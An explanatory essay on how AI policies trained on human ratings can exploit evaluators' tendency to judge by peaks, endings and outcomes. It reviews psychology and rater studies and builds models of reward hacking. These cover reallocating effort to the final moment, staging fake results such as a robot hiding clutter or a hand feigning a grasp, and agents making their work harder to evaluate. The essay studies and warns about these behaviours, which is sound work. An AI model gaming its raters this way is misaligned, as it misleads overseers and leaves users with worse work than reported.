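# Policies that exploit salience and ending heuristics of human evaluators

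## What are salience and ending heuristics, and how can a machine exploit them?

Salience and ending heuristics are shortcuts people use to judge a long stretch of behaviour from a small part of it. People using a salience heuristic judge the whole by its most noticeable moments or features, while those using an ending heuristic judge it by the last part. Psychologists have studied such shortcuts mostly in people recalling pain or pleasure. The shortcuts also matter for AI, because developers train many AI systems on human ratings, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high ratings.

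Suppose a household robot spends forty minutes cleaning a flat. Training requires thousands of ratings, and watching the full footage for each one would take too long, so the developer pays people to rate a short video that ends with a shot of a tidy living room. The raters give it high marks. But the last frame would look much the same if the robot had cleaned only the living room, or had pushed the mess behind the sofa just before the end. These shortcuts take less work than cleaning the whole flat, and if they earn the same marks, training won't discourage them.

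Some automatic judges are given only the ending. *Robometer* (2026), a paper on learned rewards for robots, includes a comparison with RL-VLM-F, which asks an AI model to compare two robot attempts by their final frames alone.

### How a policy learns from ratings

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward in future. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and in modern systems this is usually a neural network. One attempt at a task produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. A clip is a piece of a trajectory that a rater sees and judges. For the cleaning robot, the trajectory covers the whole forty minutes and the clip is the short video.

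*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which it is hard to write a formula that rewards success and nothing else, and proposed learning the reward from people instead. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair. The researchers used these answers to fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a behaviour, and trained the policy to score well on it. As the policy changed, raters compared new clips and the researchers updated the reward model. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

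This way of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The term also covers methods that train a policy directly on human ratings, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits RLHF with a decisive role in making large language models behave as people want.

To get from "this clip is better" to a number for each step, researchers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores:

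P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Here R(A) is the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to the steps of clip A, and R(B) is the same sum for clip B. The predicted probability that the rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the sums. It is 50% if they are equal, about 73% if R(A) is larger by 1, and about 95% if R(A) is larger by 3. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

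A reward of this kind is additive, meaning that each step earns its own reward regardless of earlier steps, and only the total matters. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that their version of the formula could be read as modeling a rater who is indifferent to when things happen within a clip. A rater who cares mostly about the best moment or the last one does not fit that model. Describing such a rater exactly generally requires a non-Markovian reward, which depends on the history of the trajectory as well as the current step.

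Pairwise comparison remains standard in robotics. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes its use for ranking finished policies and for training new ones. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), raters watch short videos of two robots side by side, describe what each robot did, and pick the better one. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, adds up the rewards a model gives to each step of an attempt and checks the resulting ranking against human comparisons, which reflect overall impressions of whole attempts.

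### How people sum up an episode

The best-known evidence that people's overall impression of an experience is not the sum of its moments comes from a cold-water experiment. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues put 32 male students through two trials. In the short trial, students held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter quietly warmed the water to about 15 °C, which most students still found painful. The long trial therefore included all the discomfort of the short one and added more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose the long one when asked which they would rather repeat.

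The details suggest that the ending was the cause. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial, compared with only 5 of the 11 who felt little or no relief. In a replication, 24 of 37 people still chose the long trial without the meter for reporting discomfort, which might have drawn the original students' attention to particular moments.

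The peak-end rule is the general finding that people rate a past episode largely by its most intense moment and its last one. In the cold-water trials, the worst moments were about equally bad, but the long trial had a milder last moment.

The same pattern appears when people judge what somebody else went through, which matters here because a person who rates a robot is an onlooker. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which subjects read another person's discomfort scores, taken every five minutes. The subjects judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less bad than 2-5-8, although it is the same episode with five more minutes of discomfort at the end. The longer series has a higher total (19 against 15), but its peak and end have a lower average (6 against 8), which fits the subjects' judgment. Doctors and nurses who estimated how much a patient had suffered during a colonoscopy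 also based their estimates on the worst and the last moments.

The other half of this finding is duration neglect, which means that the length of an episode has little or no effect of its own on how people rate it afterwards. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed students short, plotless films, each in a short version and one about three times as long. On a 100-point line, the pleasant films averaged 49.7 in the short version and 52.9 in the long one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that memory keeps a few snapshots of an episode, and that people rate it by a weighted average of these rather than by adding up every moment. Most of the cold-water students did not use duration in their judgments even though they could correctly say which trial had lasted longer. A rater with the complete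 record may also neglect duration.

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled 174 results and found a strong correlation, 0.58, between people's overall ratings and the peak and end of the experience. Duration had practically no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted ratings about as well. In ordinary life, an episode with a good peak and a good end is usually good overall, so it is hard to tell whether people judge by the peak and end or by the average, and judging by the peak and end is fairly harmless. Training a policy on ratings could change that, because it rewards the policy for improving the peak and end without improving the rest.

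The peak-end rule also has limits. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, review studies in which the average of an experience predicted overall evaluations better than its peak and end did, including studies of ordinary days and holidays. They conclude that the rule works better for intense episodes with clear segments, and report that its effect weakens over several weeks. A rater who scores a video of a robot wiping shelves right after watching it avoids that delay, but the video is hardly intense.

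Outcome bias is a related tendency to rate a decision by how things turned out, even when the outcome adds nothing to what the judge knows about the decision. In Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and found a larger effect, which appeared even among those who said that outcomes should not count.

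Judging by outcomes is still often sensible. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who cannot see what the decision-maker knew may have little else to go on, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. For AI systems, a more useful term is the broader "outcome-focused judgment", which means rating behaviour by how things turned out and giving little weight to how the result came about. It overlaps with the ending heuristic because results tend to come last. The tidy living room in the final frame, for example, is both an ending and an outcome. But the two can differ. If a robot breaks a vase halfway through, the damage is part of the outcome, but a rater who goes by the last few seconds may miss it.

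### What counts as exploitation

Let S be the score a rater gives after seeing what raters normally see. Let V be the value the same rater would put on the behaviour after inspecting everything, including the rooms off camera and how the robot did the work. A policy exploits the rater relative to an alternative policy when its average S is higher and its average V is lower.

This definition leaves out what the machine intends or knows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) instead defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and stretches "knowingly" to include a bias the system has learned as a kind of instinct. For ratings, it is simpler to compare S with V. The hard part is then establishing V, because somebody has to do the full inspection.

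A higher score from a few well-chosen moments is not enough to meet the definition. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, added warm colours and cartoon figures to two pages of a vocabulary app, the completion page and the final check-in page. In an experiment with 56 students, decorating either page raised ratings of the whole task. Learning did not suffer, and students who saw both decorated pages remembered more words than those who saw neither. S therefore rose with no measured fall in V.

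A harder case comes from medicine, where physicians applied the peak-end rule on purpose. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, report a trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the physicians prolonged the procedure by leaving the tip of the instrument at rest in the rectum for a short while, which hurt less than what came before. These patients rated the whole examination as less unpleasant, 4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale, although it had lasted longer. They were also somewhat more likely to return for another, which may protect their health. Whether V fell depends on what a fully informed patient would say. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that patients would probably consider the extra discomfort significant, and that a doctor who doesn't tell them about it deprives them of an informed choice.

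A machine can exploit these heuristics through reallocation or staging. Reallocation moves real effort or quality from moments the rater neglects to moments the rater weighs heavily. Suppose the cleaning robot could bring each of four rooms to 6 out of 10, but instead leaves three at 4 and brings the last, which appears in the final frame, to 9. The last room really is cleaner, and both the peak and the end rise from 6 to 9, but the total drops from 24 to 21.

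Staging makes a moment look better to the rater than it is. The robot that shoves clutter behind the sofa is staging, and so was a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to grasp it. Inspecting the ending more closely exposes staging but not reallocation, where the ending is as good as it looks but the robot did worse work in the other three rooms.

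### The four links

Training on ratings produces this kind of exploitation only if four conditions hold, and most available evidence concerns only one or two of them.

1. Raters of machines judge by peaks, endings or outcomes. The classic experiments concern pain, films and surgery, and evidence on people who rate machines is a separate matter.
2. The reward model captures the habit. An additive reward cannot single out the last step merely for being last. It can do so indirectly if something in the scene gives the ending away, such as the robot rolling back to its charger. Where developers train on ratings directly, the habit reaches the policy without this step.
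3. Optimisation finds the behaviour that the habit favours. Kaufmann and colleagues list the exploitation of errors in human judgment among the possible pitfalls of RLHF. Still, trial and error can only reinforce what the policy at some point tries, and a robot that never happens to push anything behind the sofa will not learn to hide clutter there.
4. Behaviour elsewhere suffers. This is likeliest when time, battery or effort is scarce, so that polish in the last room comes at the expense of the others, or when faking a result is cheaper than achieving it. A robot with time to spare can finish well and clean the other rooms too.

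## Do people who rate machines judge by peaks and endings?

Sometimes they do, but usually only a little. Researchers have found that endings have extra influence on how people respond to robots, image classifiers, chatbots and search engines. However, several of the experiments cannot separate the effect of the ending from other effects, and one dataset of conversations shows the opposite. Some of the extra influence is also reasonable, because the end of a clip can show things that the middle cannot.

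### Robots

In the experiment closest to the peak-end rule, Hang, Ono and Yamada (2021, *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism*) showed 136 people online a video of two virtual robots arranging tables and chairs in a meeting room. One robot's battery dies, and the other, fully charged, shares its power. Some people saw this rescue at the end, after dull scenes such as typing at a computer, and the others saw it at the beginning. In a separate check, most viewers of each version picked the rescue as the most impressive part, so the two versions had the same peak at different times.

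The viewers then said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give to the robot whose battery had died. This is a version of the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum of money. Those who saw the rescue last offered 512 yen on average, and those who saw it first offered 409 (p = 0.039). The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, and the position of the rescue explained only about 3% of the variation in offers.

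So moving a scene to the end can change how people treat a machine. But the gift was hypothetical, and it went to the robot that received help, not the one that behaved impressively. The researchers did not ask anyone how well either robot had worked. A tendency to respond to whatever came last, with no special role for the peak, would also produce this result.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 corrections by 120 people who watched a real robot arm pick up and place objects and could stop it to change its course. On one account, a person's opinion of the robot falls steadily in the moments before they step in. On the "peak-and-drop" account, which the peak-end rule inspired, it first rises while the robot seems to be making progress and then falls.

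Nobody can observe these opinions directly, so the researchers trained one scoring function for each account. One had to give the robot's successive states falling scores, and the other had to give them scores that rose and then fell. The steady-decline scores were more useful for both predictions the researchers tested. Estimates of where the person wanted the object to go diverged from the true goal by 0.159 with steady decline and 0.239 with peak-and-drop, where zero is a perfect match. Predictions of when the person would intervene were off by an average of 0.94 seconds with steady decline and 1.11 seconds with peak-and-drop.

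This is only mild evidence against the peak-end rule, which describes how people sum up an episode afterwards. The scores track opinion during the episode, and every episode in the data ended with someone intervening. Peak-and-drop was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had to estimate when each peak occurred.

### Late errors and trust

People trusted an image classifier least when it made a serious error at the end of a session, according to *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025). The study had 364 people work with the classifier, either as military operators looking for threats or as social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw 14 images. The classifier raised a false alarm on the first image, the last, a random one in between, or none, and the researchers varied how serious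 the mistake seemed. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.11 after an early error, 3.01 after a late error overall, and 2.72 after a serious late error.

That low figure does not prove that the error's lateness reduced trust. In the military version, people trusted the classifier significantly less after a serious late error than after mild errors or none. But isolating the effect of timing requires comparing a serious error at the end with the same error at the start, and Freel and colleagues do not list that comparison among their significant differences. When they excluded participants who had seen no error, the overall effect of timing was still significant, but barely (p = 0.047). In the social media version, no individual comparison was significant. Some participants in that version wrote that a mistake on the first image had put them off until the classifier got the others right,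 which could not happen after a mistake on the last image.

The same gap affects an experiment with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to screen out bots. In *Continuous error timing in automation*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had an automatic system make a run of errors early, midway or late in the task, or make no such run, while keeping its average reliability the same. People trusted the system significantly less after a late run than after no run, which the researchers read as support for the peak-end rule. But a run of errors could lower trust whenever it occurs, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of bunching the errors together.

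Earlier robot experiments that Freel and colleagues review also conflict. In one, trust dropped most when the robot failed at the end of the task, while in another, severe errors did more harm at the beginning.

### Searches and conversations

A web search often takes several queries, and a conversation takes several turns, so researchers can score each part and see which part's score best predicts the overall rating. Jiang and Allan (2016) did this in *Correlation Between System and User Metrics in a Session* for 80 search sessions by 20 people, with about five queries per session. They scored each query's results by how many relevant pages it returned and how near the top those pages were. After each session, the searchers rated how well they had done and how difficult the task was. The table gives the correlations.

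| Quality of results | Self-rated performance | Rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Last query | 0.37 | −0.44 |
| Average of all queries | 0.35 | −0.33 |
| Worst query | 0.35 | −0.36 |
| Best query | 0.27 | −0.19 |
| First query | 0.26 | −0.18 |
| Sum of all queries | −0.02 | 0.09 |

The last query predicted ratings best, but barely better than the plain average. With only 80 sessions, the true value behind the 0.37 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.55, so the order of the top three rows means little. The worst query predicted ratings better than the best one, perhaps because, as Jiang and Allan point out, good queries turn up in most sessions. The sum did not predict ratings. That resembles duration neglect, but people also type more queries when a search is going badly, which raises the sum in sessions they rate poorly.

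Another of their results suggests that a query's position matters little. Some standard measures of search quality give later queries less weight. In this study, a fifth query counted two-thirds as much as the first. Removing this discount should have improved the predictions if searchers judged mainly by the ending, but it changed the correlations of the two best-performing measures of this kind by no more than 0.02.

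Later work found a clearer effect. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2019), a laboratory study of complex search tasks, found that satisfaction with the whole session correlated most with the last query. *Cascade or Recency* (2020) builds this into a family of formulas for scoring search sessions, which matched users' satisfaction better than existing formulas did. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) still describes them as among the best predictors. However, the influence of recent queries varied greatly with the task's difficulty and complexity, so a developer could not correct for it by a fixed amount.

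Findings for chatbots conflict. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) asked paid raters to chat with one of four bots for six messages a side. The raters marked each reply during the chat and gave the bot an overall score from 1 to 5 at the end. Marks for later replies generally predicted the overall score more strongly than marks for earlier ones, which the researchers see as a possible recency bias. But the pattern could also arise because the first replies were mostly greetings and pleasantries, which give a rater little to judge.

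Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, studied conversations in which a system helps the user with a task. They found that a successful suggestion in the final turn influenced the overall impression more than the earlier turns did.

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, found the opposite. In their study, 51 users put their own questions to human agents who imitated an AI search system. Afterwards the users graded every turn and then the whole conversation. The researchers used the grades for single turns to predict which of two conversations the same user had liked more. Giving early turns more weight raised accuracy from 86.6% to 87.8% with the users' own grades, and from 66.5% to 68.0% with grades from outsiders.

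These gains are small. The conversations were also short, averaging about three agent turns, and users had just reviewed each turn before giving the overall grade, so they had little chance to forget the beginning. This makes the result a poor guide to how someone would rate forty minutes of robot footage from memory.

### When the ending deserves extra weight

An example in *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) shows why the average rating of a conversation's turns can be the wrong standard for the whole. A user asks an automated system for a cab and later tells it to cancel the ride. The turns have an average rating of 3.7, which would normally indicate success, but the whole conversation is rated 1, which is reasonable because the user did not get a cab. Similarly, people tend to stop searching once they have found what they wanted,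 so a search often succeeds or fails on its last query, and a strong correlation between that query and overall satisfaction need not be a bias.

The end of a clip can matter even when the task is unfinished, because it determines what can happen next. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. Two clips start four steps from the goal and last two steps each. The robot walks towards the goal in the first clip and away from it in the second. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a model that adds up the rewards predicts that raters will be split evenly. But nearly everyone would choose the first clip, where the robot ends up two steps from the goal instead of six.

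Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar pair of clips to argue that people judge by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let B(s) be the most reward that an agent could still collect from state s onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of one step is B(before) − [reward + B(after)]. When we add up the steps of a clip, the states in the middle cancel out and leave:

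regret(clip) = B(start) − [sum of rewards + B(end)]

In the example, B(start) is −4. The clip that approaches the goal has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the clip that moves away has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. With lower regret counting as better, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

Regret and summed reward can also favour different clips. In another of the researchers' examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but stops before the crash, so it contains no penalty. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape, which incurs a penalty. Summed reward favours the first clip, while regret favours the second.

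To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rules of a delivery game and collected 1,812 choices between clips. A van gains 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses a few on most steps. The regret model had an average prediction error of 0.57, against 0.62 for the usual model, which sums rewards, and 0.69 for guessing. The advantage was modest, since the regret model typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 57% and the usual model gave it 54%. But when the researchers compared pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still leaned towards the clip that had improved the van's prospects more, so they were taking account of what could follow.

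A rater who follows the regret model considers where a clip starts as well as where it ends. For example, in one clip the robot starts two steps from the goal, wanders for four steps and ends up two steps away again. In another, it starts ten steps away and walks straight to within six. Someone who goes by the ending will prefer the first clip, even though its regret is 4 and the second clip's is 0. Staging doesn't deserve high marks under the model either, because it leaves the flat no closer to being clean.

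When luck plays a part, the full regret model scores the decision, not its outcome, so buying a lottery ticket is scored as a mistake even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either, and that training or the design of the rating screen can influence which they use.

Late behaviour can also be better evidence about a machine that learns as it works. If such a robot wipes the first shelf badly and the last one perfectly, a person deciding whether to use it tomorrow may be right to look mainly at the last shelf. Voters who judge a government by its final year may be reasoning in the same way. If the robot's policy is fixed, though, the first shelf is just as informative.

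A different justification applies when the machine's product is the rater's own experience. If someone talks to a chatbot for comfort, their memory of the conversation is part of what they get from it, so a warm ending may make the conversation more valuable to them. The patients whose colonoscopies ended gently benefited in this way, since they remembered the examination as less unpleasant. Still, a good memory does not cancel the extra minutes of discomfort, so this argument justifies giving the ending some extra weight but not neglecting the rest.

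The argument fails for the cleaning robot, because the bedroom is still dirty however fondly the user remembers the living room. It is also weak for outside raters, who judge on someone else's behalf and may not know what the experience was like. In the data from Chu and colleagues, outsiders' overall grades matched the user's in only a third of conversations on a five-grade scale, and in 62% when the researchers merged the top two grades. Outsiders missed some things that had annoyed users, such as impolite or one-sided answers.

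### How to tell a good reason from a lapse

Knox and colleagues point out a special case that would make a useful experiment. If two episodes start in the same state, have predictable results and end where nothing more can happen, regret and summed reward always favour the same episode, because B(start) is equal for both and B(end) is zero. Any extra weight that raters still put on the ending must come from something other than regret.

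Suppose raters watch a video of a robot cleaning four rooms, the kitchen very well and the other three passably. Half of the raters see it clean the kitchen first, and the rest see it clean the kitchen last. Both videos show the same work, take the same time and leave the flat in the same state. The researchers show everyone all four finished rooms, and explain that the robot doesn't learn on the job and that they want a rating of this attempt only. The raters don't live in the flat, so their memories of the cleaning aren't part of its benefit. If the video that ends in the kitchen still gets higher ratings, none of the good reasons above can explain the difference.

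The next step would be to vary what raters can see while they rate. One group would rate from memory after a single viewing. Another would have pictures from every stage of the cleaning on screen and could replay any part. If the preference for a good ending were much weaker in the second group, the likely cause would be forgetting or inattention. To tell which, the researchers could quiz some raters straight after each room and others only at the end. Low scores on the early quiz would suggest inattention, while high early scores and low late ones would suggest forgetting. A short delay before rating would also test memory. Smith and colleagues cite older psychological work in which recent information had the most influence when people judged immediately, so the delay should weaken an effect that depends on the last room being fresh in memory.

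For chatbots, researchers could compare ratings from people who had a conversation with ratings from people who only read it. If the readers also give the ending extra weight, their reason can't be that a good ending leaves them with a pleasant memory of having had the conversation.

Raters might keep this preference even when they can see the full record. The subjects who judged the discomfort scores 2-5-8-4 to be less bad than 2-5-8 had all the numbers available, so forgetting probably doesn't explain their answer. In the cleaning experiment, the researchers could show raters with this preference both videos, point out that the robot did the same work in each, and ask whether they want to keep their ratings. Raters who change their ratings are admitting a mistake, but those who keep them may just like work that finishes well.

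## What would the best policy look like if only the peak and the ending counted?

The best policy would save nearly all its effort for the last step and make that step the most impressive one. A small model shows why this is best and when a biased rater would do little harm.

Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to spread over 10 steps, such as ten rooms that a robot cleans one after another. Quality at a step is the square root of the effort spent there, so doubling a room's quality takes four times the effort. All the rooms matter equally to the owner, which makes the mean quality the true value of the work. The rater, however, uses this formula:

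score = 0.3 × peak + 0.3 × last step + 0.4 × mean

The peak is the quality of the best step. Giving weight only to the peak and the ending is much more lopsided than most experiments with robots and chatbots suggest, but it makes the effect easy to see.

If the agent spends one unit on each step, every step has a quality of 1, so the score and the mean are both 1. Because returns diminish, no other split gives a higher mean, but some give a higher score. If the last step is also the peak, its quality counts toward the peak, the ending and the mean, with a total weight of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.04 = 0.64. Every other step counts only toward the mean, with a weight of 0.04, which is a tenth of the mean's total weight.

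Extra effort at a step raises the score in proportion to the step's weight divided by its quality. At the optimum, this ratio must be the same at every step, or the agent could gain by moving effort from one step to another. Quality is therefore proportional to weight, and the last step ends up 16 times as good as any other. With 10 units of effort to spend, the last step has a quality of about 3.11 and each of the others about 0.19. The last step takes 9.66 units of effort, and the other nine together take the remaining 0.34.

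| Policy | Score | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| Even effort | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Peak at an earlier step, plus a strong ending | 1.56 | 0.64 |
| Peak and ending on the same step | 2.06 | 0.49 |
| Same, but no step can exceed a quality of 2 | 1.57 | 0.93 |

So the best policy for the score doubles it and halves the value of the work.

The same calculation works for weaker biases. Let b be the share of the weight that goes to the peak and the ending together, and let the agent have n units of effort for n steps. The mean quality under the highest-scoring policy is then 1/√(1 + (n − 1)b²). With ten steps and b = 0.1, it is 0.96, a loss of 4%. But if the rater still gives a tenth of the weight to a single final step in a longer task, the mean falls to 0.71 with 100 steps and 0.30 with 1,000. A slight bias could therefore do serious harm in long tasks. However, real raters may instead give extra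 weight to the last tenth of the footage, however long it is, in which case the length of the task makes no difference.

A ceiling on quality limits the damage much more. A clean room can't get much cleaner, so suppose no step can exceed a quality of 2. The agent then spends 4 units on the last room and spreads the other 6 evenly, which leaves each of the other rooms at a quality of 0.82. In a 100-step task with the same ceiling, the mean quality would be above 0.99. The damage is therefore worst in tasks where the agent can keep making a single moment more impressive by putting more into it.

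The model also assumes the steps are independent, which is reasonable for rooms but not for building a wall on a foundation. If the last step can never be better than the worst step before it, an agent scored only on its ending does best by spreading its effort evenly. A showy moment in the middle could still raise the peak.

### When faking beats working

So far the agent has only reallocated real effort. Now suppose it can also stage the last step, and that one unit of staging looks to the rater like c units of real work but adds no quality. To maximize its rating, the agent should put all of its last-step effort into staging if c is above 1, and none if c is below 1.

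With c = 4 and no ceiling, the score rises to 4.07 and the real mean quality drops to 0.09. With a ceiling of 2 on how good a room can look, one unit is enough to fake a perfect last room, which leaves nine units for the other nine rooms. The score is then 1.64 and the real mean is 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.93 that comes from honestly polishing the last room.

With this ceiling, staging does the most damage when it takes only slightly less effort than real work. The agent then wastes nearly 4 units on appearances, and the real mean falls to about 0.73. If staging takes less than about a fourteenth of the effort of real work, the real mean is higher than under honest polishing, because almost all the effort goes into the other rooms. The owner may still object that the robot didn't clean the room that looks best.

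Faking becomes harder when the rater looks at more than one thing. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use the example of a student with a test and homework. Studying improves both results, while cheating on the test and copying homework each improve only one. Suppose an hour of studying contributes 2 units to each result, and an hour of cheating or copying contributes 3 units to one. Replacing an hour of studying would then take 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in total. The teacher can therefore weight the test and homework so that the student does best by only studying, even though cheating is the faster way to improve either result alone. If the replacement took less than an hour, no grading scheme that rewards better results could get the student to study at all.

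For the cleaning robot, the two results might be the final frame and the amount of dust in its bin. Cleaning improves both, but pushing clutter behind the sofa improves only the frame. A rater who looks only at the final frame misses this difference, so any fake that takes less effort than cleaning will beat cleaning.

Staging may also become more attractive as agents become more capable. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will start using resources to make its work harder to evaluate. Their partial argument rests on diminishing returns to real work. A variant of the ten-step model has such a threshold. Suppose each unit of staging adds a constant 0.25 to how good the last room looks, on top of its real quality, with no upper limit. If the agent has less than about 4.1 units of total effort,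 it does best without staging. Above that, further real work on the last room adds less than staging does, so the agent puts every additional unit into staging.

### What happens to the things a score omits

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes the same basic problem in economics. One of its examples is a factory that pays workers by the piece. If quantity is easy to measure and quality isn't, workers may produce more at the expense of quality, or neglect the machines. The paper shows that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus for the measurable part of the job. The nearest equivalent in AI training is to optimise less strongly for a rating that misses much of the work.

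Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. This is because if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so it would not have finished optimising.

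The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy they give it to maximise includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the system maximises the sum of the first two and no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, the designers gain at first, then lose as the system keeps optimising.

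The theorem applies to ratings if we treat the quality of each step as an attribute. For a rater who looks only at the ending, it implies that the quality of every earlier step falls to its minimum. A peak score doesn't fit the theorem directly because any step could become the peak. In the ten-step model, the weight on the mean also keeps the quality of the other steps slightly above zero.

The agent's abilities determine how bad the minimum is. A robot that can only skip rooms leaves nine of them uncleaned, but one that can also dump the last room's rubbish in the others can make them worse than they were. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for every level of utility, the possible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. The second condition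 loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns guarantee this condition under some further technical assumptions.

Raters usually give neglected steps some weight, and Wang and Huang cover that case with a model much like the ten-step one. They compute a distortion index for each aspect of quality by dividing the weight it has for the agent by the weight it should have. In the ten-step model, the index is 6.4 for the last step and 0.4 for each of the others, which correctly predicts where effort goes. But their claim that an index above 1 means too much effort doesn't hold in general. If three equally important steps have indices of 1.8, 1.05 and 0.15, and returns follow a square root, the middle step gets only 25% of the effort, less than the third it should get, because the first step gets so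 much.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers objectives that score outcomes and ignore the actions behind them. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed objective of this kind brings about catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something useful. Showing raters the whole video wouldn't be enough to avoid this result, because an outcome can be defined to include everything observed along the way.

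### Luck, hidden costs and rare disasters

Some errors in outcome-focused judgment average out in training. Suppose raters mark a surgeon's decisions as Baron and Hershey's students did, at 0.85 when the patient lives and −0.05 when the patient dies. They will underrate a good surgeon on an unlucky day. But over many operations, a surgeon who loses 8% of patients averages 0.78, and one who loses 16% averages 0.71, so training on enough of these ratings favours the safer surgeon. Quadrupling the number of ratings halves the random error in the average.

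Collecting more ratings does not correct for harm that raters never see. If a robot saves time by dragging furniture across the floor and a rug hides the scratches, no rater will account for them in the score. Even a million ratings would only give a more precise estimate of how good the job looked to raters.

Rare disasters are visible when they happen, but they may not happen during training. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point per episode but causes a disaster worth −20,000 points once in 10,000 episodes. On average, the disasters lose 2 points per episode, twice what the shortcut gains. The chance of seeing no disaster in 2,000 rated episodes is 0.9999^2,000, or about 82%, and in that case the shortcut looks like an improvement. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, the developer would need about 30,000 episodes.

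Even if evaluators see the disaster, their ratings may not penalize it enough. On a scale from 1 to 10, giving one episode in 2,000 the lowest mark instead of the highest lowers the average by less than 0.005. A shortcut that makes the other episodes look slightly better would easily make up for that.

Fund managers can exploit the same weakness deliberately. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) imagine a man named Oz with no investment skill who starts a $100 million fund. He sells options that pay the buyers $1 million each if some event with a 10% chance happens that year, and puts all the money in government bonds at 4%. In nine years out of ten, the options expire worthless and the fund earns 15.5% before fees. In the tenth, the buyers collect and the investors lose nearly everything. Oz has a 59% chance of avoiding a crash for five years, and his expected fees over that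 time exceed $19 million.

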